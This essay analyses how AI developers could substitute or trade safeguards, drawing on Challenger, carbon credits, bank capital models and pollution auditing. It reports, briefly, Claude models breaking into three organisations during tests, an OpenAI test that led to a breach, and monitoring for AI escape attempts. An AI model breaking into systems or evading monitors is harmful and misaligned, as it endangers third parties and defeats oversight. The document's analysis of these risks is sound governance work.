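The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's bad decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), uses official documents and interviews to trace how engineers and managers came to accept a fault that their own design rules did not allow.

The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected no damage to the rings. On the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers investigated, decided they understood the cause, and calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal. They also had the second ring as a backup, and NASA flew again. When later flights brought back more damaged rings, engineers and managers went through the same steps and judged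 each new case against the damage they had already accepted.

NASA also made formal exceptions. In 1982 it concluded that it could not rely on the second ring, because the joint could open slightly under pressure. It then waived its own requirement for a backup. In 1985, after gas had got past the first ring in one joint and damaged the second, NASA made the problem a formal bar to launch. The manager of the booster project waived the bar for each later flight. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might not seal in the cold, but their managers overruled them. A joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

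Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. She argues that managers mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule, and that they came to accept an alarming fault as a tolerable risk through the official reviews. This should worry anyone who relies on forms and signatures to make sure substitute controls are adequate, because NASA had documented the shortfall, made someone responsible for it and had each waiver signed.

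The 24 missions that returned safely before the *Challenger* disaster also misled people. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen more than a third of the time.

Vaughan's study is strong evidence that exceptions can accumulate, and it shows how. It offers almost no evidence of how often this happens, because she chose a case that ended in catastrophe and organisations grant many exceptions that do not. Airlines defer repairs every day, but within limits and deadlines fixed in advance. NASA relaxed its limit as the damage grew and set no end date for its waivers. The nuclear plants whose fire patrols lasted for years also had no deadline. The lack of fixed limits or deadlines is therefore a plausible explanation for why some exceptions accumulate, though two or three cases cannot establish it.

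The NASA case is the evidence from other industries that applies best to AI developers. Like AI developers, NASA had skilled engineers working on a new technology, a schedule that mattered to powerful people, and a danger that gave few clear warnings. OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face breach was similar in some ways, but it involved missed signals more than approved exceptions, and it unfolded over weeks instead of years.

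### What Anthropic's policy made staff do

Holden Karnofsky published a personal account of Anthropic's old safety policy when the company replaced it in February 2026. He had a stake in the change. He had pushed for it for about a year and led the rewrite, and he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also helped invent such policies in 2023, so his criticism of them is partly criticism of his own work.

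Karnofsky's main success story is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built the filters, and other teams had to fit them into products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide on exemption requests, and get partner companies that serve the models to use the same filters. These teams had different managers, and not all of them thought the danger was serious. According to Karnofsky, the policy made it common knowledge that the company's leaders wanted the work done, and it brought one responsible officer into decisions across the company. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without it, although he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort. Anthropic credits the policy in similar terms, but neither the company nor Karnofsky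 is a neutral source.

Karnofsky also says that having to explain changes in published reports discouraged Anthropic staff from making ones that would increase risk, without forbidding any particular change. Supporters of declared substitutes would hope for this effect. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why they met the standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed an exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often remarked that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky doesn't say how many changes staff abandoned for this reason or how many went ahead anyway.

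Karnofsky's account of security is less encouraging. Staff concentrated on a few measures, above all limits on how much data could leave the company's systems. He worries that they neglected less interesting fixes that would have protected against a wider range of threats. Colleagues also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated insiders. Disagreement about what a requirement means gives teams plenty of room to bargain over what would satisfy it, but Karnofsky doesn't report any team trading one safeguard for another.

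Karnofsky thought the requirements for later models undermined discipline. People generally understood them to include protecting model weights from government-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could not do in time without slowing down, possibly for years. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline was far away. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think that anyone made an unreasonable judgement. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that models had crossed the higher thresholds.

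This is direct testimony that an unattainable rule can weaken honesty inside a developer, but it doesn't show that relaxing the rule is the best remedy. If managers are tempted to misjudge whether a threshold has been crossed because of what would follow, the company could keep the consequence and have outsiders make the judgment. Some critics add that Anthropic employees had told them the policy would bind the company, and they ask what a commitment is worth if the company can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky replies that the revision was long and laborious, so the company can hardly make such changes at will.

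He expects the new public goals to motivate staff even though missing them will not stop development, because a miss will annoy leaders, embarrass the company and count in performance reviews. He also says that the old policy never made people sacrifice every other objective to its safety goals, so less may have been lost than critics think. He admits that he doesn't know whether the new goals will work as well. His account concerns commitments that a company loosened, whereas a compensating control is supposed to keep the original standard, so it might damage discipline less, or less visibly.

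### Models that run without safeguards inside the company

*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing in Washington on 29 September, where Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI and not at a developer, said that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. Chan said that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he didn't name any. He also described the AI tools that investigators had used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable", which would make lapses harder to find afterwards.

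Chan and Manning have interests of their own. They study AI policy for a living, and the day before the briefing they published a paper warning that AI might soon accelerate its own development. Their co-authors on that paper included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so they have ties to the companies they were criticising. Chan also commented on a draft of Williams and Freund's article, so the two GovAI sources are less independent of each other than they look.

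The companies' own admissions are stronger evidence because they are embarrassing. Anthropic said that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. OpenAI said that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. In practice, the sandbox then served as a compensating control, whether or not anyone had called it one or asked if it was strong enough.

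These admissions show that safeguards were absent at two companies, but not that permission to substitute caused the absence. They might even support the opposite view, because a worksheet like the one for payment cards would have required someone to list the sandbox as the substitute and explain how the company had tested it against a model without its usual restraints.

### Which effects a developer should plan for

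| Possible effect | Strength of the evidence | How far it carries to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct excuses a lapse | Mixed. The average shrinks towards zero after correction, and the experiments on workers disagree | Not far. The risk looks greatest for credit that is public or that a team regards as its own |
| A duty becomes a price | Moderate for a low price, from one small field experiment | To token internal charges, more than to expensive credits |
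| Exceptions become normal | Strong on how it happens, weak on how often | Furthest of the findings from other industries |
| Teams bargain over credit | Almost none | Unknown |
| Staff declare shortfalls | Weak. One interested witness describes a restraining effect | Direct, but from one company |
| A named owner keeps the substitute working | Weak. An officer helped at Anthropic, but signatures did not protect *Challenger* | Depends on the owner's power to refuse |
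| People keep rules that they can meet | Weak to moderate. One detailed account, with a plausible mechanism | Direct, but from the person who led the change |

The invented figures suggest that, of these effects, the loosening of standards at each renewal deserves the most attention. If moral licensing raised the monitoring's miss rate by 24%, the size of List and Momeni's effect, used here only for illustration, the half-sealed cluster would go from 0.2 incidents a year to about 0.25. If instead the company renewed the permission three times, and each time accepted double the previous miss rate because nothing had gone wrong, the cluster would have 1.6 incidents a year. That is eight times the original figure, although no single renewal would look reckless compared with the one before it.

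A named owner and a public record would not be enough to prevent this, since an owner can sign every renewal and the record can list them all. The head of security should judge each request against the miss rate of 1 in 50 on the first form, and should not accept a worse rate because of three quiet months. Someone also has to count the exceptions across the company, because a team requesting its first may not know that four others already depend on the same monitors.

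## Do credits stand for real reductions in risk, and who can certify them?

A head of security can test monitors and count exceptions inside one company, but a developer that buys safety credits cannot do the same at the company that sells them, so it has to trust whoever issued the credits. If the credits represent less safety than their face value, the buyer takes on risk that nobody has removed elsewhere. Regulators of pollution, wetlands and banks have faced this problem, and researchers have measured some of their failures.

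### Five tests for a credit

Most of the tests for a good credit come from carbon markets, where a project that cuts emissions earns credits and sells them to a polluter. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, describe the usual ones. In terms that also fit AI developers, a credit has to meet five conditions:

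- The seller would not have made the improvement without the money from the credit. This is additionality.
- The improvement lasts. A protected forest can burn down, and a developer can switch off a monitor.
- The harm does not move elsewhere, which carbon traders call leakage. A developer that tightens the rules on its own cluster might send its riskier experiments to a contractor.
- Only one party counts the improvement towards a target.
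- The unit measures what people care about, so that two credits with the same face value prevent about the same harm.

Probst and colleagues combine several of these conditions in one ratio:

real share of credits = *A* × (*B* − *P* − *L*) / *C*

*B* is what emissions would have been without the project, *P* is what they were with it, and *L* is leakage. *A* measures additionality on a scale from 0 to 1, and *C* is the number of credits issued.

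In the earlier invented trade, developer A improved its safeguards and lowered its hazard from 70 units to 60. Suppose that no cap covers A and that it earns 10 credits for this work. It has also moved some experiments to a contractor, which adds 4 units of hazard there, so the true reduction is 6 units. If there was an even chance that A would have done the work anyway, *A* is 0.5 and the expected reduction is 3 units, or 30% of the credited amount. If developer B uses all 10 credits to justify 10 extra units of hazard, the expected total rises by 7 units, although both companies' accounts balance.

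An inspector can measure *P*. Nobody can observe *A* or *B*, because both describe what would have happened without the credit.

### What a simple unit leaves out

American builders who want to destroy a wetland can often get permission by paying to restore one somewhere else. The rules call for equal value and function, but Salzman and Ruhl (2001), in *Apples for Oranges*, report that regulators measured most of these trades in acres. By that measure, a restored acre in an empty valley makes up for a destroyed acre of marsh above a town, even though the marsh may have cleaned the town's drinking water and held back floods, and the restored acre does neither for anyone.

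Salzman and Ruhl classify the differences that a unit can hide as differences of place, kind or time. All three arose in a Californian scheme that let oil refineries emit more organic vapours in return for reductions in vehicle exhaust, tonne for tonne. Vehicles spread their fumes across a whole region, but a refinery concentrates them on its neighbours. Refinery fumes may also cause more cancer than vehicle fumes, and the two peak at different times of day. People living next to a refinery could therefore breathe worse air even if the tonnes balanced.

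A safety credit could hide just as much. If a regulator issued one credit for every thousand hours of computing that a developer monitored, monitoring a weak chatbot would earn as much as monitoring a model that can break into other companies' networks. Monitoring for escapes would also earn as much as monitoring for theft. Developers would start with the models that are cheapest to monitor, which are probably the least dangerous. Salzman and Ruhl warn that in extreme cases a poor unit can encourage the harm it was supposed to limit.

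A more detailed unit would help, but it would make trading harder. If a credit records the model, the pathway and the month, few buyers will need exactly what a seller has. The market turns into barter, and somebody has to judge whether each exchange is fair. Salzman and Ruhl doubt that the ordinary permit process can do this, because both the agency and the traders have reasons to let questionable trades through. They recommend more checks after a trade, when reviewers can see what it achieved.

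### Carbon credits that did not cut carbon

Probst and colleagues found 14 studies, covering 2,346 carbon credit projects, that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the project. They applied the results to 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. Of these, 812 million, or more than five in six, probably did not represent real reductions in emissions.

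| Project type | Real share | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Subsidised wind farms looked no less profitable than unsubsidised ones |
| Forest management in the US | 0% | Owners who already logged little earned credits for beating a regional average |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Projects overstated how much households used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Plants made more of the gas so that they could destroy it |
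| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Projects predicted unrealistic losses of forest |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | Plants made more of the gas, but the increase was smaller |

These figures are rougher than they look. Probst and colleagues entered 0% wherever studies found no statistically significant effect, so they may have missed small real reductions. Two research teams that examined the same 26 forest projects estimated the real share at about 11% and 19%, and agreed only moderately about which projects were better. But the review also leaves out later fires and double counting, and including them would lower the figures. The errors would have to be enormous for the true average to be near 100%.

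The gas plants show that a project can pass the additionality test and still inflate its baseline. Nobody destroys these gases without being paid or forced to, so the destruction was genuine, but the plants inflated the baseline it was measured against. An AI developer could do the same by leaving its isolation unfinished until it could earn credits for finishing it. The American forests suggest a different problem, that the developers with the best safeguards would be the first to apply for credits. A regulator that compared them with the industry average would then give them credits for work they had already done.

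The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the world's largest offset programme, let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. Outside approval did not ensure that its credits stood for real cuts in emissions. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) studied 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which were registered to receive credits. They wanted to identify farms that companies would have built anyway, without estimating each farm's profits.

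They looked for pairs of wind farms, one built with credits and one without. A company that built a farm without credits must have expected it to pay for itself. A farm built with credits in the same state and year should then have been viable without them if it was larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm with credits opened in Jangi, Gujarat. Ten miles away, a company built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, in a less windy place and three miles farther from a substation.

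Calel and colleagues found 257 subsidised farms that beat an unsubsidised one on size, wind and distance. These farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. That share is a minimum, because the test misses any farm that would have gone ahead anyway but has no suitable neighbour for comparison. The method assumes that these three factors account for most of what makes a farm profitable. The result held when Calel and colleagues compared farms within the same village, or with the same make of turbine.

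The Indian government, an accredited independent evaluator and the CDM's board had each reviewed and passed every project. The main test compared the project's expected return with a benchmark. If the benchmark was 12%, a project that would return 11% without credits and 13% with them passed. The developer supplied the forecasts, and a slightly lower wind forecast could turn a failure into a pass. Calel and colleagues calculate that a lottery would have given fewer credits to the wind farms that plainly did not need them. They suspect that India's preference for large projects in good locations made the selection worse, and that the board lacked the resources and political freedom to reject such projects.

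A safety regulator would find this test harder to apply. Wind farms resemble one another, but with perhaps five leading AI developers, there may be no comparable company that built the same safeguard without credits. The best evidence of what a developer would otherwise have done is in its own internal plans.

### Why capped markets have a better record

Under a cap, the regulator only has to measure factories' emissions and check that the total stays within the cap. It doesn't need to know why a factory cut its emissions.

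The American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, worked well by this standard. In 1995 power companies emitted 40% less than their permits allowed, and Salzman and Ruhl cite estimates that trading cut compliance costs by up to 40%. Cheap low-sulphur coal also helped.

Europe's carbon market opened in 2005, but governments issued too many permits and the price collapsed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph, who argues for a similar market in AI, reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. His figure does not separate the effect of the cap from that of recession or subsidised wind and solar power. Still, the low price made the surplus visible, and regulators could correct it for the whole market at once. When regulators discover that an offset programme has issued bad credits, they have to investigate project by project,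 often after polluters have already used the credits.

The two systems can also be combined. For years, European companies could use CDM credits to cover part of their emissions, so every worthless credit they used from an Indian wind farm effectively raised the European cap. According to VoxDev, which publishes economists' summaries of their research, the Paris Agreement and new Chinese and Indian schemes still allow offsets under rules similar to the CDM's.

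A cap on computing power alone would resemble the sulphur market, since cloud providers already meter computing. Christoph's risk-weighted permits also depend on a judgement of how safe each developer is, which cannot be metered. If the regulator relies on the developer's own estimates, the scheme starts to resemble bank capital rules.

### Banks that calculated their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve every model first.

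This is the closest parallel to AI developers that rate their own safeguards. In both cases a company estimates its own risk, the estimate determines how much protection it must pay for, and the company knows far more than the people checking it.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested the banks' honesty by comparing different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default. They could do this because banks moved their loans to the new system gradually, as supervisors approved each model. At any given time, one bank's estimate might affect its capital requirement under the new rules, while another bank's estimate, for a loan still under the old rules, did not.

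For the same borrower in the same year, banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The pattern points to incentives, though honest mistakes could explain some of the gap. Banks charged at least as much interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests their lending staff knew about the risk. Banks that were short of capital gave lower risk estimates, and the mismatch with actual losses was worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Behn and colleagues found no sudden cut in the estimates for old loans when those loans moved to the new system. The problem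 was concentrated in new loans, as if the models had become less accurate once money depended on them. The study does not calculate whether the extra lending was worth the added risk.

An AI developer would benefit from the same bias. Developer B in the invented market has a true multiplier of 1.4 and uses 100 units of compute, so it owes 140 permits. If it understated its risk by 25%, it would owe only 105 and save $42 million at the earlier price of $1.2 million per permit.

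Bank supervisors could eventually compare the estimates with thousands of actual defaults. An AI regulator would have very few catastrophes to compare with a developer's forecast. It could still copy the test that Behn and colleagues used, by asking a second team with nothing at stake to rate the same safeguards and checking whether the developer's ratings consistently differ from that team's.

### Changing who pays the auditor

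Independent auditors seem like a useful check on companies that overstate their own performance. In Gujarat, industrial plants that pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Until 2009 every plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The state had tried to keep these auditors honest. It recertified them every two years, limited how many plants each team could audit, made plants change auditors after three years, and could ban anyone who filed a false report. None of this worked well. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution that damages the lungs, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors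 probably never took them.

In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
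- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked for plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the system mattered more than the auditors' character.

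The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most to lose from accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of the four changes produced the effect, and they think the changes depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if a plant can still bribe the auditor without anyone checking, and a fixed fee fails if it doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Copying only the cheapest change is therefore risky. Roughly three plants in ten also filed no audit in a given year, so the experiment provides no evidence about those plants' honesty.

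For AI, the repeat measurements would be the hardest part to reproduce. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later. A second team can likewise attack the same filters or stage the same escape attempts, but it cannot directly measure whether overall risk is low. Random assignment of evaluators would also help little, because there are only a handful of developers and a few qualified evaluators, some of whom depend on those developers for access to models.

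### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Credits could be based on what developers spend, which is easier to count than risk, but developers may not spend what they pledge. In its best-known safety pledge, made in July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". By Arbel's account, the team received only 1% to 2%.

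Even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what total it is a percentage of. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, it had promised 20. Once its total reached 1,000 units, the same 20 would be only 2%. A share of 1% to 2% is a clear breach if measured against the 2023 total, but it could be close to what the company promised if measured against a much larger later one. The team also could not have received four years of computing in less than one year. Outsiders had no published accounts to settle the question.

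If OpenAI had earned a safety credit when it made the promise, the credit would have failed the test of lasting effect within a year. It would have had trouble with the other tests too. OpenAI needs some alignment research to make its products work, so part of the spending might have happened anyway. Researchers could have counted the same experiment as both safety work and ordinary product development. The unit also measures effort rather than any reduction in risk.

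A regulator could fix the accounting by defining the total, requiring logs and issuing credits only for computing that the team had used. The credits would then prove that the research took place. But nobody would know how much risk the research had removed, so the credits would not justify accepting a weaker network barrier.

### Who could certify a credit or a substitute now

Nobody yet has the job of certifying that one AI safeguard is as good as another, though several groups do part of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a more general gap, which is that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

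| Certifier | Who chooses and pays | What they may see | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Anthropic chooses, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval; it is unclear who pays | The Risk Report with very few redactions, though reviewers may divide it between them | No, they comment and recommend |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI named them; it is unclear who pays | Selected topics inside the company | No known power to stop a run or release |
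| Californian officials | The state | What developers must publish or report | Not before release, though the state can seek penalties later |
| Federal evaluators, under one proposal | The federal government | The model before release | No |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on independence. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic wants to avoid teams whose revenue and success depend *entirely* on AI companies continuing to work with them, which allows some payment. Reviewers may publish their criticisms of the report and of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information.

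These protections are better than those in place for Gujarat's plants before the experiment, but Anthropic still picks the reviewer, and nobody has to repeat the reviewer's work. The report can also be divided between reviewers. If one reads the section on security and another reads the section on filters, neither might be able to judge whether stronger controls in one area make up for weaker controls in the other. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead even if both reviewers object.

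OpenAI's assessors work inside the company, so they may learn more about daily practice despite their limited access. They could test whether monitoring catches staged escapes, which is most of the checking the half-sealed cluster needs. But OpenAI's leaders decide what to do with the findings.

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an independent auditor. Auditors working under Californian or Illinois law could certify a substitute control only if the law let them observe it in operation and withhold approval. They would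 be more credible if the developer did not choose them.

Federal evaluators could have similar problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal to require NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre's staffing. The proposal also relies on a new industry of private assessors. The institute suggests that, with only about five leading developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself.

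A closer copy of the Gujarat system would have a public body assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. The body could begin with narrow claims for which two teams can compare numbers, such as the miss rate of a particular monitor.

### Protecting a market against weak credits

Market designers have several ways to limit the damage from credits that turn out to represent smaller reductions in risk than claimed. Some of these methods require information that AI developers do not have.

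| Safeguard | How it works | What it requires | Available for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | A buyer needs several credits to cover one unit of risk | The share of earlier credits that proved real | No |
| Reserve | The issuer holds back some credits to cover reversals | The chance that an improvement will fail | No |
| Expiry | A credit lapses on a set date or when a new model arrives | A date or an event | Yes |
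| Limits on exchange | A credit counts only against the same kind of hazard | An agreed list of pathways | Mostly |
| Narrow eligibility | Only measures that few would take unpaid can earn credits | Knowledge of normal practice | Partly |
| Checking before issue | A second team must confirm the result first | A test that others can repeat | For some controls |

Wetland regulators already discount credits, sometimes requiring four or five restored acres for each acre lost. The European Union's code of practice for AI similarly requires developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026). Such a margin is sensible even when nobody can calculate it precisely, but a discount on traded credits can backfire.

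If one safety credit in six were real, as in the carbon review, a regulator might require six credits for each unit of risk. Developer B could remove a unit itself for $2 million, so it would pay at most about $333,000 per credit. Developer A's genuine improvements cost $500,000 per credit, so A would stop selling. A company with worthless credits spends nothing to produce them, so it would keep selling. The discount would therefore push the share of real credits below one in six.

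Reserves have failed in a similar way when the issuer underestimated the danger. A study of 57 forest projects, cited by Probst and colleagues, found that they had received 26.5% more credits than they should have after a proper allowance for fires and other losses. A reserve for AI credits would need an estimate of how often safeguards stop working, and a single new jailbreak could defeat the filters behind many credits at once.

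Making credits expire requires much less information. A regulator could cancel every credit for a monitor when the developer trains a new model, then issue new ones only if the monitor passes its tests again. Limits on exchange, which are nearly as simple, would let a developer use better escape monitoring to offset a shortfall in isolation against escape, but never to offset weak protection against theft. Regulators would still have to decide how finely to divide the hazards, and each division would leave companies with fewer trading partners.

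Checking results before issuing credits offers the most protection where a test exists. Among the cookstove projects, exaggeration was lowest under the method that metered the stoves or their fuel instead of asking households how often they used them. Testers can measure filters and escape monitors in a similar way, by counting how many attacks get through. Developers have no equivalent measurement for safety research, a good internal culture or a promise to share discoveries, so a cautious regulator would issue no tradable credits for them.
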